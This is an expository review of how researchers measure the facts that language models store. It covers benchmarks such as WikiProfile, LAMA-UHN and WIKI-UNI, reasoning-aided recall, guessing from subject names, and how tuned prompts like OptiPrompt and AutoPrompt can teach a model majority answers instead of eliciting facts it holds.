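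The benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten tasks for each. One of the facts is that Bobby Paterson was the bassist who helped form the Scottish band Love and Money. In the first task, the model has to continue the opening of the article, which is cut off just before Paterson's name. This passage gives the band's city and year of formation and names three other founders. The second task gives the passage and then asks who the bassist was. Four tasks ask about the fact without the passage; two ask for the bassist, and two reverse the question and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of those questions.

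The researchers tested 13 models and sampled eight answers per task. A model passes a task if more than half of its gradable answers are correct. It counts as encoding a fact if it passes either passage task, and as knowing the fact if it passes all four short questions. They measured knowing both with and without reasoning, which is text that the model writes for itself before answering. They always measured encoding without reasoning, so that a model could not work out the answer step by step.

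| Model | Encoded | Encoded, known without reasoning | Encoded, known only with reasoning | Encoded, not known either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 14.9% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 21.5% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 65.7% | 10.3% | 19.6% |
| Gemma3-27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 8.6% | 31.6% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.9% | 10.4% | 3.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma3-1B | 14.3% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 13.0% |

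If encoding is the right test of what a model holds, GPT-5's miss rate $m$ without reasoning is about 35%, and Gemma3-27B's is above 50%. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* suggests that a model may be able to express, in the right context, some of the knowledge that other researchers could find only in its internal states.

Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the definitions, because a model must pass more tasks to count as knowing a fact than as encoding it. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each task, with or without the passage, would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66% of them, even though the passage made no difference. A score from ordinary questions in one direction only would miss fewer encoded facts than the table suggests. GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 82.9% of the facts it encodes, so a probe using only those questions would miss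 about 17% of them. GPT-5 passed both reverse questions for 74%.

The multiple-choice tasks give separate evidence that the models know facts they fail to produce on reverse questions. When the models only had to recognise the answer among four options, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. Many models could therefore pick out the band they had failed to name. Wording had little effect in this benchmark. The researchers found no significant difference in accuracy across 104 comparisons between a question close to Wikipedia's phrasing and a more conversational one. BERT's trouble with "plays in" and "plays at" may be largely limited to older models and fill-in-the-blank prompts.

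### Could the passage give the answer away?

A passage of about 100 words can contain clues that a short question lacks, such as a person's country, period and profession. A model might combine these to make a good guess at a fact it never stored. The encoding score would then include false positives, and some apparent failures to recall a fact would be cases where the model does not know it.

On the benchmark, Gemini-3-Pro encodes 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it encodes, it recalls 84.6% in the first group and 63.3% in the second. The researchers conclude that models store rare facts but have trouble recalling them. Passages that contain clues could produce the same pattern, since a clue would help most with the facts the model had seen least.

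The researchers took several precautions against guessing. The answer never appears in the passage. A language model selected the facts and was told to reject any that a reader could guess from the text, such as the country of an airline based in Johannesburg. Further checks kept only 36% of the first candidates, and a later step removed pairs of questions that were trivial or did not match. The researchers also raised the pass mark from more than half of the answers to more than 99%, and the leading models still encoded nearly all the facts. The higher mark excludes inconsistent guesses, but a model could still pass by confidently making the same guess eight times.

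In another check, fewer than 0.5% of facts were known without reasoning but not encoded, and this held for every model. The passage tasks therefore miss very few of the facts that the short questions find. The check does not measure false positives, where a model completes a passage from clues in the text without having encoded the fact. Gemma3-1B completed only 14.3% of the same passages, so clues that any reader of English could use cannot be common. Larger models are better at guessing, however, so their false positive rate could be higher.

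None of these checks measures how often a model completes a passage about a fact that was not in its training data. Passages about invented people, or about events after training ended, would give a direct estimate. The previous section's formula for $k$ shows how much this rate matters. The table assumes that the passage tasks never miss a stored fact ($m = 0$). $S$ is the encoding score, and $f$ is the share of unstored facts that the model guesses from the passage.

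| Model | $S$ | $k$ if $f = 0.2$ | $k$ if $f = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.953 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.764 | 0.71 | 0.53 |

Even if GPT-5 correctly guessed half of the facts it had not stored, it would have to store about 91% of the total to reach its score. The finding that leading models store most of these facts is therefore fairly safe, unless the great majority of the answers can be guessed from the passages. The estimate for Gemma3-27B depends much more on $f$. Both models were tested on facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, so the percentages may be lower for facts from other sources.

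### What reasoning recovers

Comparing GPT-5 with and without reasoning avoids the difference between the two definitions, because both conditions use the same four questions and the same rule. With reasoning, the share of facts that GPT-5 knows rises from 61.8% to 84.1%.

Reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have encoded. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* reports that reasoning let models trained for it recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but did not know directly, compared with 5–15% of the facts they had not encoded. (Elsewhere the paper gives 5–20% for unencoded facts, and its figures for GPT-5-mini work out at about 19%.) The best models have few unencoded facts. Gemini-3-Pro had only about 40, so each one it recovers moves the percentage by more than two points.

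The researchers considered whether reasoning merely makes the answers more varied, which would produce more correct answers by luck. More variety would raise the number of questions with at least one correct answer out of eight, but it could not raise the number that the model answers correctly nearly every time. Both numbers rose in the models trained to reason. In the Gemma3 models from 4B upwards, which reason only because the prompt tells them to, the first number rose and the second fell. More varied guessing would produce the same pattern, so extra correct answers from those models are weaker evidence of stored facts.

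A model might also infer an answer from other facts. If it knows that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a club there that booked new bands, it could infer the venue of the band's first concert without having stored it. The researchers think this explanation is less likely because their questions don't require a chain of steps. They accept that inference would also give encoded facts some advantage, since a model that lacks a fact often lacks related facts too.

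### Why reasoning helps on simple questions

*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied the mechanism directly. It tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B, whose reasoning users can switch on and off, so each model has the same stored knowledge in both conditions. The models answered 1,000 difficult factual questions from SimpleQA-Verified and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions sample covered only four relations, each with a very large number of possible answers: manufacturer, record label, author and spouse.

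The main measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct, with $k$ up to 100. It rose with reasoning for every model on both sets, and at some values of $k$ it nearly doubled for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Lucky guesses inflate pass@k because only one of the answers has to be correct. Comparing results with and without reasoning at the same $k$ only partly corrects for this if reasoning leads to more varied guesses. However, lucky guesses are rare because the relations are difficult, and accuracy on a single answer also improved. Questions labelled in the dataset as needing several steps did not benefit more than simple ones, although there were fewer than 100 of them in one count and the estimates are imprecise.

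Reasoning text can improve recall even when it has no relevant content. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning that Gemini-2.5-Flash had written with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain does not come just from switching the reasoning mode on. The extra text apparently lets the model do more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew as the text lengthened to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

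This is unusually clean evidence for the lower-bound argument. A repeated "Let me think." carries no information about which object belongs to which subject, so premise 2 holds. The extra correct answers must come from the model's own parameters, either as stored facts or as better guesses from related ones, though authors and spouses are hard to guess.

Filler raised pass@k, but not to the level of real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning also matters. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the factual statements from each piece of reasoning and removed those that repeated the question or linked an answer to it. They then gave the remaining list to the model with reasoning switched off. The lists helped more than filler of the same length, even after a stricter filter removed every statement that mentioned the answer. For example, the model gave a wrong name when asked for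 the tenth king of Nepal, but answered correctly when given its own list of the first nine kings.

In that case the model wrote the list itself, so it received no new information from outside. But a list of nine kings narrows the possibilities for the tenth, which can make it hard to tell whether the model recalled the name or inferred it. A researcher who wants to count only facts that the model stores directly would have to decide whether this one qualifies.

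False statements in a model's reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check every fact extracted from the reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Difficult questions probably lead to both kinds of error, and the gap was smaller when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, but it did not disappear. Reasoning can therefore cause some misses even though it prevents others. Keeping only the attempts whose facts had all passed the check raised accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%, but this gain relies on web search and does not show what the model could have recalled alone.

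## Correct answers on facts the model does not know

Prompts can make models fail on facts they know, so premise 3 of the lower-bound argument is sound. But the bound depends on the other two premises, that a correct answer shows a stored fact and that the prompt carries no information about which object belongs to which subject. A model can violate the first by guessing correctly, even with a plain handwritten prompt, and an optimized prompt can violate the second by carrying that information.

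### Guessing from the subject's name

*E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019), first titled "BERT is not a knowledge base (yet)", describes a quiz in which a contestant correctly answers that the native language of the actor Jean Marais is French. Since Jean is a common French name, the quizmaster then asks about Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor whose surname looks Italian, and the contestant answers "Italian". The contestant scores one out of two, but may have guessed the first answer from the name without knowing the fact.

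BERT-base gave the same two answers. It also gave Albanian as the native language of Orane Demazis, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and English for Annick Alane, all French-speaking actors.

To measure how much such guesses contribute to LAMA scores, Poerner and colleagues deleted the questions with helpful names. The remaining questions form LAMA-UHN, where UHN stands for "unhelpful names". The first filter deletes a fact if the subject's name contains the answer, as in "Fiat Multipla is produced by ____". This removed 12% of all facts and 81% of those about manufacturers. The second filter covers people's names and uses BERT. For Jean Marais, the researchers asked BERT which language "Jean" is a common name in, and did the same for "Marais". They deleted the fact if French was among BERT's top three answers to either question. This removed 58% of the native-language facts and 56% of the nationality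 facts.

The scores below cover T-REx and the part of LAMA about births and deaths.

| Model | All questions | Without answers in names | LAMA-UHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 29.2% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| BERT-large | 30.6% | 24.6% | 23.0% |
| BERT-base, with a vector in place of the name | 29.1% | 29.2% | 28.2% |

The last row helps to rule out another explanation for the drop, that the deleted questions were about better-known subjects. Here Poerner and colleagues replaced each name with a single vector, which a separate program had learned for that subject from Wikipedia. The model could no longer read the name, and its score hardly changed when the filters removed questions. So the deleted questions were probably not much easier in other ways, and BERT's nine-point drop came mostly from losing the helpful names. (The 28.2% does not measure BERT's own knowledge, because the vectors bring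 in information from outside.)

However, the nine points are not a count of false positives, because the filter also deletes facts that BERT may have learned, such as that Jean Marais spoke French. Some of the remaining questions may contain weaker cues. Names can also cause misses, if a model has learned the fact about Ceccaldi but answers from his surname instead. Still, on the T-REx part of LAMA-UHN, Zhong and colleagues found that BERT-base with handwritten prompts scored 21.8%, while a rule that gives the most common answer for each relation scored 23.8%.

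### Answers that follow the prompt

A model can also guess without using the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, tested for this with a new dataset, WIKI-UNI. It has the same 41 relations as T-REx, but every object within a relation occurs equally often, so no city is a more common birthplace than another.

| | LAMA (T-REx) | WIKI-UNI |
|---|---|---|
| Facts covered by the five most common correct answers | 48.0% | 7.8% |
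| Questions covered by BERT-large's five most common answers | 57.9% | 52.2% |
| Score for always giving the most common answer | 22.0% | 1.7% |
| BERT-large's score | 30.4% | 16.5% |

BERT kept giving the same few answers on WIKI-UNI, whereas answers drawn from stored facts should have been about as varied as the facts. Cao and colleagues then hid the subject as well, as in "____ was born in ____", and recorded what BERT predicted for the second blank. In more than half of the relations, these predictions correlated above 0.6 with the answers BERT gave when the prompt included the subject. The researchers call this "guided guessing", in which the prompt determines a default set of answers and the subject has only a moderate influence.

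Lost guesses may not explain the whole drop from 30.4% to 16.5%. WIKI-UNI has more facts with rare objects, and BERT may have stored fewer of those. BERT's 16.5% on WIKI-UNI is also almost ten times the score of a constant answer, compared with 1.4 times on LAMA. BERT therefore uses the subject, although this includes reading clues in the name. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022) mentions another possibility, proposed by Dufter and colleagues in 2021. The model may compare the subject with all the objects of the right type and choose the most similar one. It could then link a Florentine poet to Florence without having stored the poet's birthplace.

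The default answers also affect which prompt scores best. For the relation "work location", the handwritten prompt "X used to work in ____" scored 11.0%, while the mined prompt "X was born in ____" scored 40.3%. The mined prompt can produce correct work locations because some people work in the city where they were born and large cities are common answers to both questions, but these matches are poor evidence that BERT knows where someone worked.

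Cao and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each prompt's default answers and the true distribution of answers. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. For work location, the mined prompt reduced it from 19.1 to 2.2. Averaged over relations, the divergence was 12.3 for handwritten prompts, 10.4 for mined prompts and 10.3 for AutoPrompt. The corresponding scores were 30.4%, 39.5% and 40.4%. Cao and colleagues conclude that better prompts merely fit the answer distribution better.

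That conclusion goes too far, because a prompt that gets BERT to answer with the right type of word also moves its default answers closer to the truth. The prompt "X is ____ citizen", which BERT completed with adjectives, scored zero and had a divergence of 24.7. Replacing it with a prompt that draws out the right type of word lowers the divergence, but also lets BERT express any citizenships it has stored.

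Cao and colleagues also tested whether solved examples help BERT find the correct answer or only the correct type of answer. They put ten examples before each question, none of which had the correct object. BERT-large's score rose from 30.4% to 36.2%. But among objects of the same type, the correct one moved up the ranking for 33% of questions and down for 31%, which is close to what chance would produce. The examples therefore helped BERT identify the type of answer but gave it almost no help in choosing among answers of that type. This helps elicit facts that BERT has learned, but it also makes a lucky guess more likely on facts it hasn't, especially when the type has few members, as continents do.

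### Questions about events after training

The false-positive rate $f$ is hard to measure because researchers rarely know which facts a model lacks. Events after its training are an exception. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 2, a family of models whose training text is public, on such events. The four-option multiple-choice questions covered events after 25 March 2025 and came from the news quiz RealTime QA and from Wikipedia articles on current events. Random guessing would score 25%.

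Models might still know the answers to some of these questions from earlier text, so Ye and colleagues made each question open-ended and had three OLMo 2 models answer it 11 times each. They dropped a question if any of the 33 answers was correct. Their main results use the remaining questions.

| Model | RealTime QA, filtered | Current events, filtered | RealTime QA, date limit only | Current events, date limit only |
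|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.9% | 32.9% | 24.6% | 47.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 38.2% | 36.4% | 32.0% | 52.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 43.6% | 43.8% | 41.8% | 60.5% |

The largest model picked the right option about 44% of the time for events that should be missing from its training data, even though it never produced the answer to the open question. It could probably rule out some options as implausible. The guess rate rises with model size, so part of a larger model's lead on a multiple-choice probe may come from better guessing.

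These figures are approximate because the filter keeps only questions that the models failed in open form, and these may be harder to guess than typical questions about new events. On current events, scores were 15 to 17 points lower on the filtered set. On RealTime QA they were higher, although removing answerable questions should lower them, so the two sets may differ in other ways.

Even a rough guess rate can change how a score should be interpreted. OLMo 2 32B scored 80.2% on questions about web text it had seen in training. Assuming no misses, the earlier formula for $k$ puts the share of known facts at 74% if $f$ is 0.25, but only 65% if $f$ is 0.44. The 65% figure also assumes that the two sets of questions are equally easy to guess, which is uncertain because Ye and colleagues built them from different sources.

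The same issue affects Ye and colleagues' result for rare subjects. The 7B model scored 53.6% on questions about subjects that appear only once in the training text, which they compare with the 25% baseline. A better baseline would be the roughly 33% that the same model scored on unseen events, which reduces the margin from 29 points to about 20.

### How OptiPrompt trains a prompt

All the guesses so far rely on the model's training, sometimes helped by the answer options or the prompt's wording. A prompt can also give the model new information, most obviously by including a text that states the answer. Cao and colleagues put a retrieved passage before each question. BERT-large's score rose from 34.8% to 64.1% on questions whose passage contained the answer, and fell slightly, from 25.4% to 23.3%, on the rest.

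Part of the gain remained when the answer was hidden in the passages, with an overall score of 35.7% compared with 30.4% without passages. The remaining gain was largest where BERT could work out the hidden word from the rest of the passage. This makes the earlier concern about clues in WikiProfile's passages more serious.

An optimized prompt contains no passage about the subject, so anything it teaches must come from the example facts. OptiPrompt, the method that Zhong and colleagues introduced, produces a separate soft prompt for each relation:

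1. The researcher decides how many trainable vectors to use and where to place them. The version with the best score copies the layout of the handwritten prompt. For "X is ____ citizen", it puts one vector before the blank and one after it. They start out as BERT's own vectors for "is" and "citizen".
2. The training program freezes BERT, so none of its 110 million parameters can change. Only the prompt vectors can, which in this example means 1,536 numbers.
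3. The program inserts the subject of an example fact and reads off the probability that BERT gives to the correct object.
4. It adjusts the vectors slightly to raise that probability. It uses 800 example facts in batches of 16 and goes through them ten times, making 500 adjustments in total.

The training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r}\log P(o \mid t_r(s))$$

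where $D_r$ is the set of example facts for relation $r$, $s$ and $o$ are the subject and object of a fact, and $t_r(s)$ is the prompt with that subject inserted. The loss is low when BERT gives the correct objects high probabilities.

Freezing BERT keeps new facts out of its parameters, but the prompt vectors can still store information. The loss falls whenever the correct objects become more probable, whether the prompt elicits a fact stored in BERT or just raises the probability of a common answer.

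Suppose BERT stored no facts about native languages, and the vectors could only set the same list of probabilities for every subject. The loss would be lowest when each language's probability matched its share of the example facts. BERT would then answer "French" for everyone, as in the earlier example of a score that contains no information about $k$.

### What the example facts give away

Zhong and colleagues checked what a simple program could learn from the same example facts without a language model. The simplest rule always gives the majority answer for the relation, and as the first section noted, it scores 17.3%. Their second program, a naive Bayes classifier, also looks at the words in the subject's name. It gives each possible object $o$ the score

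$$P(o \mid r)\prod_i P(o \mid w_i)$$

where $P(o \mid r)$ is the object's share of the example facts for the relation and $w_i$ is the $i$-th token in the subject's name. $P(o \mid w_i)$ measures how often the object goes with names containing that token. The program adds one to every count so that an unseen combination does not get a probability of zero.

| Relations | Majority answer | Naive Bayes | BERT-base, handwritten prompt |
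|---|---|---|---|
| All 41 | 17.3% | 24.6% | 31.1% |
| "Capital" and "capital of" | 0.2% | 0.3% | 68.0% |
| Many subjects share an object | 23.2% | 28.6% | 32.4% |
| Subjects may also have several objects | 11.0% | 21.8% | 24.7% |
| "Member of" only | 2.2% | 59.6% | 67.1% |
| "Manufacturer" only | 8.9% | 62.0% | 85.5% |

For "member of", the program learned that a subject with "football" in its name, such as the Ghana Football Association, probably belongs to FIFA. For "manufacturer", it learned that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala. These results contradict the assumption that facts about some subjects do not help predict facts about others.

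The table also shows which handwritten scores are good evidence of knowledge. On the two relations about capitals, the example facts are almost useless for guessing, so most of BERT's 68.0% probably reflects stored facts. On "member of", BERT scores only 7.5 points higher than a program that counts words. The handwritten prompt made no use of the example facts, but BERT could have learned a similar link between football and FIFA from its own training text, without storing each association's membership.

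Individual answers can be just as ambiguous. In the previous section, two prompts failed to get BERT to give the citizenship of the Norwegian Jens Evensen, but AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt both succeed. The naive Bayes program also answers "Norway", using only his name and the example facts. The tuned prompts may have elicited a fact BERT held, or taught it which names tend to be Norwegian.

### The same training on random parameters

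The fact that a simple program can learn these patterns does not prove that a prompt does. To test this, Zhong and colleagues trained OptiPrompt on a network with BERT's design but random parameters. Such a network has stored no facts, so any success in this random-weights control must come from the example facts. It scored 19.9%, compared with 50.8% for trained BERT. (Both figures are for a reduced test set, whose answers are single tokens in the vocabularies of all the models in the comparison.)

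Nearly all of the control's correct answers were majority answers. On the full test set, it scored 72.3% on "continent", where the majority answer is Antarctica, and 60.1% on "native language", where the majority answer is French. The main exception was the relation for languages that a person speaks or writes. Only 7.3 points of the control's 25.3% score there came from the majority answer, because it sometimes answered "English" and sometimes "French".

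In a second control, Zhong and colleagues randomised only BERT's token embeddings and kept the rest of the model as trained. OptiPrompt then learned more than the majority answers, scoring 45.8% on "member of" and 42.8% on "applies to jurisdiction", where the majority answer accounted for only 2.2 and 8.0 points. Subject names in "applies to jurisdiction" usually contain the answer, as in "Australian Senate", so the prompt may have got the network to copy a word from the subject.

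Neither control measures how many of trained BERT's correct answers were taught by the prompt. A random network is harder to steer than a trained one, so the control may underestimate what a prompt can teach BERT. BERT may also already know many of the facts that the control gets right. Subtracting the control's score from BERT's therefore may not give the number of facts BERT knows. The next section discusses how to use the control.

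Scores on individual relations suggest that OptiPrompt both teaches BERT answers and elicits facts it already knows. On "genre", OptiPrompt raised BERT's score from 0.8% to 63.6%, but always answering "jazz" would score 55%. On the relation between a place and its administrative area, it raised the score from 23.3% to 41.4%. Neither random control got above 2.3% with OptiPrompt on that relation, so the kind of teaching these controls detect can't explain most of the gain.

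The gains Qin and Eisner reported vary similarly. Their soft prompts, initialized from handwritten ones, raised BERT-large's score by 22.2 points on T-REx, but by only 1.5 points (from 9.7% to 11.2%) on the part of LAMA about births and deaths. One explanation is that birthplaces and dates are harder to predict from example facts. Another is that BERT stored few of these facts, so better prompts could recover few more of them.

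### Prompts made of words

Prompts made of words seem able to teach a model answers, even though AutoPrompt scored 0.0% on the network with random parameters. Zhong and colleagues found that for six relations, AutoPrompt's prompts made trained BERT give the majority answer more than 95% of the time.

| Relation | End of the prompt | Majority answer | Handwritten prompt | AutoPrompt | Always the majority answer |
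|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genre | "acid ____" | jazz | 0.8% | 55.3% | 55% |
| Position played | "defensive ____" | midfielder | 0.5% | 41.7% | 42% |
| Occupation | "musician turned ____" | politician | 0.6% | 13.6% | 14% |
| Employer | "computing succeeded ____" | IBM | 6.8% | 7.8% | 8% |
| Instrument | "electric ____" | piano | 7.6% | 23.1% | 23% |
| Position held | "consecrated ____" | bishop | 8.0% | 27.2% | 27% |

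The prompt ending in "consecrated ____" produced "bishop" for every subject. Shin and colleagues' filter for proper nouns and correct objects did not remove "consecrated", which is neither. The word leads BERT to predict "bishop" because BERT already associates the two. A network with random parameters has no such associations, which helps explain why AutoPrompt failed on one.

In all six relations, AutoPrompt's score is within about a point of the score from always giving the majority answer. BERT may know some of these facts, but a prompt that produces the same answer for almost every subject doesn't show that it does. Together, the six relations account for nearly a third of AutoPrompt's advantage over the handwritten prompts on T-REx, about 3.5 of 11.1 points.

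Adding even one ordinary word to a prompt can greatly change a model's answers. With the handwritten prompt for "position held", "X has the position of ____", BERT answers "bishop" for 9.5% of the subjects. LPAQA's version adds "a" before the blank, and BERT then answers "bishop" for 50.9% of the subjects, although only 27.3% were bishops. Accuracy rose from 8.0% to 16.1%, and all of the gain came from facts that Zhong and colleagues' control models could also predict.

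Favouring common answers can also cause misses. BERT correctly places the mountain Snowdon in Europe with LPAQA's prompt, but answers "Antarctica" with AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt. For the producer of the SNES-CD, a games device, it answers "Sony" with LPAQA's prompt but "IBM" with the other two. Youssef and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues called this problem "object bias" in optimized prompts in 2023.

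### Choosing among existing prompts

LPAQA found the prompt with "a" by choosing among candidate wordings, without using gradients. A person could have written the same prompt by hand and got the same answers from BERT, but choosing prompts by accuracy systematically favours those that bias the model towards common answers.

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, measured how much the choice of prompt can raise a score. They tested nine models, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, on LAMA-UHN, with an average of 12 candidate prompts per relation and five solved examples in each prompt. Earlier work had chosen prompts by their accuracy on many additional examples, which a user with only five examples would not have.

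Perez and colleagues instead chose prompts using only the five examples. In one method, they hid each example in turn, showed the model the other four, and measured the probability it gave the hidden answer. They averaged this probability over all 120 orders of the examples. Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points lower than the best prompts and closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one. For the largest GPT-3 model, the method found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random choice.

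They conclude that earlier work overestimated how well language models learn from a few examples. Some of the extra 5 to 7 points may still come from stored facts that a better wording draws out, rather than from false positives. Choosing one prompt out of 12 conveys at most 3.6 bits of information, which is far too little to teach individual answers but enough to select a prompt whose default answer is common.

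Choosing the highest-scoring prompt can also inflate a score by luck. Suppose 12 prompts are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 30%, and a researcher tests each one on 120 questions. The standard error of each score is about 4.2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 12 scores will on average be almost 7 points too high. The inflation is smaller if all the prompts are tested on the same questions, because their scores will tend to rise and fall together. Testing the chosen prompt on new questions removes this error, but not a real bias toward common answers.

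### How much a prompt can carry

A soft prompt can hold far more information than AutoPrompt's 74 bits, but a model might respond to only a small part of that information.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a model can reproduce from one vector. They froze the model, placed a vector in front of a text, and trained the vector until the model reproduced more than 99% of the text's tokens correctly. The longest texts reproduced this way were 1,568 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B and 80 tokens for Pythia-160M, which is closer in size to BERT-base.

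A model can predict part of an ordinary text without help, so Kuratov and colleagues also used sequences of random words. For the larger model, the limit was then 792 tokens, and the vector supplied about 4,500 bits of information. For the smaller model, the limit was 65 tokens, and the vector supplied about 500 bits.

Teaching a majority answer takes far less than that, about 14 bits by the earlier count. A rule such as "if the name contains 'football', answer 'FIFA'" takes about 29 bits, 15 to identify the word and 14 to identify the answer. By this rough count, a vector carrying 500 bits could hold 17 such rules, and AutoPrompt's 74 bits could hold two. Kuratov and colleagues found that capacity grows almost in proportion to the number of vectors, so five 500-bit vectors could hold more than 80.

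These numbers show what is possible, not what OptiPrompt's vectors contain. Kuratov and colleagues trained each vector to reproduce one particular text, which is a different task from applying rules to new subjects. Pythia and Llama also generate text from left to right, while BERT fills in blanks. But a soft prompt's small size doesn't guarantee that it teaches the model nothing. Memorising the 800 example answers would not help on the test, which uses different facts, but learning a few general rules would help and would take up little room.

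Word prompts can also force particular answers if a researcher optimizes a separate prompt for each question. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took passages from Wikipedia and searched for up to ten tokens to place before each one so that a chosen token would become the model's top prediction for the next token. They tested Llama-7B and two Falcon models. The search succeeded at least 97% of the time when the target was the token that really came next in the passage, and at least 85% of the time when it was any of the 75 tokens that were initially most likely. In some cases, adding four tokens or fewer made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

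A factual probe that searched for a separate prompt for each fact could therefore score close to 100%, but the score would mean very little because a similar search could produce many wrong answers almost as easily. A prompt for a whole relation is more constrained, because the same vectors or words have to work for up to 1,000 subjects. It can favour different answers for different subjects only by using something in their names or something the model has stored about them. A search for a single-fact prompt lacks this constraint, so it needs another safeguard, such as the penalty described earlier for moving away from the meaning of the original question.

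## Ways to estimate knowledge without counting what was taught

A tuned prompt can both elicit facts and teach answers, so its score needs correcting before it can serve as a measure of knowledge. The experiments of Zhong and colleagues suggest two corrections. One subtracts the score of the random-weights control, in which the same tuning is applied to a network that holds no facts. The other excludes every fact that a model without stored knowledge could predict from the example facts, and scores only the rest.

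### Easy facts and hard facts

Zhong and colleagues fitted three models to the example facts to find which facts were predictable: the naive Bayes program, a BERT network with random token embeddings, and a BERT network with entirely random parameters. They trained all the parameters of both networks, so the networks could learn more from the examples than a prompt could. They call a fact easy if at least one of the three models predicts it and hard otherwise, which gives 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

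| Prompt | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| LPAQA | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the handwritten prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but by only 2.4 points on hard ones, so most of its gain is on facts it could have learned from the examples. OptiPrompt beats AutoPrompt by 7.4 points on easy facts and 6.3 on hard ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that OptiPrompt is better both at learning from the examples and at eliciting facts.

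Each column, like the overall score, gives every relation equal weight, however few of its facts are easy. The overall scores therefore cannot be recovered by averaging the columns in proportion to subset size. For OptiPrompt, that average is 46.2%, but the actual overall score is 48.6%. "Capital of" has only one easy fact, which AutoPrompt gets right and OptiPrompt gets wrong. Leaving out this relation would widen OptiPrompt's lead on easy facts from 7.4 to about ten points.

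### The two corrections on four relations

The corrections can be compared only if the correct answers on hard facts are counted as a share of all facts in the relation. For religion, 219 of the 473 facts are hard and OptiPrompt gets 116 of them right, which is 24.5% of 473. The last row averages the same calculations over all 41 relations.

| Relation | OptiPrompt's score | Score minus control | Hard facts answered, as a share of all facts |
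|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 86.3% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Religion | 76.5% | 22.8% | 24.5% |
| Country of citizenship | 47.1% | 37.1% | 30.2% |
| Place of birth | 20.6% | 20.3% | 12.5% |
| Average of all relations | 48.6% | 32.0% | 21.4% |

On continents, the corrections agree because they remove almost the same answers. The easy facts are the 705 places in Antarctica. The control gets exactly those right, and BERT with OptiPrompt gets 704 of them right.

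On religion, the control gets all 254 easy facts right, while BERT gets 246. Subtracting the control's score from BERT's therefore removes eight more correct answers than BERT gave on those facts. Counting only BERT's correct answers on hard facts leaves out just the 246.

Citizenship shows a different problem. The control gets about 97 facts right, nearly all by giving the majority answer. The three fitted models together predict 217 correctly, because they also pick up links between names and countries. BERT gets 163 of those 217 right, so the hard-fact count removes about 66 more answers than subtraction does.

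The gap is proportionally widest for place of birth. The control gets only about three facts right, although always giving the most common city would get about 6% right, so the tuning did not find even that answer. Subtracting the control's score therefore removes almost nothing. The hard-fact count discards 76 of BERT's 194 correct answers, which is probably too many, because the handwritten prompt, which nobody tuned on examples, gets 78 of the 101 easy facts right. BERT may know these birthplaces or may be guessing a large city from the person's name, but the tuning is unlikely to have taught them.

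Subtracting a control's score can also remove far too little. On the "member of" relation, OptiPrompt scores 64.0%, and subtracting the random-weights control leaves 61.8%, but the hard facts OptiPrompt answers make up only 5.3%. The control's prompt never learned that football associations belong to FIFA, whereas the naive Bayes program did. OptiPrompt also learned this on the network with only its embeddings randomised, and subtracting that network's 45.8% would leave 18.2%.

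The result also depends on the tuning method. AutoPrompt scored 0.0% on random parameters, so subtracting that control score leaves its 42.2% unchanged, ten points above OptiPrompt's 32.0%. But OptiPrompt does better on hard facts. AutoPrompt's prompt for a player's position makes BERT answer "midfielder" almost every time, which gets 100% of the easy facts and none of the hard ones. The control score of zero is therefore weak evidence about what AutoPrompt can teach trained BERT.

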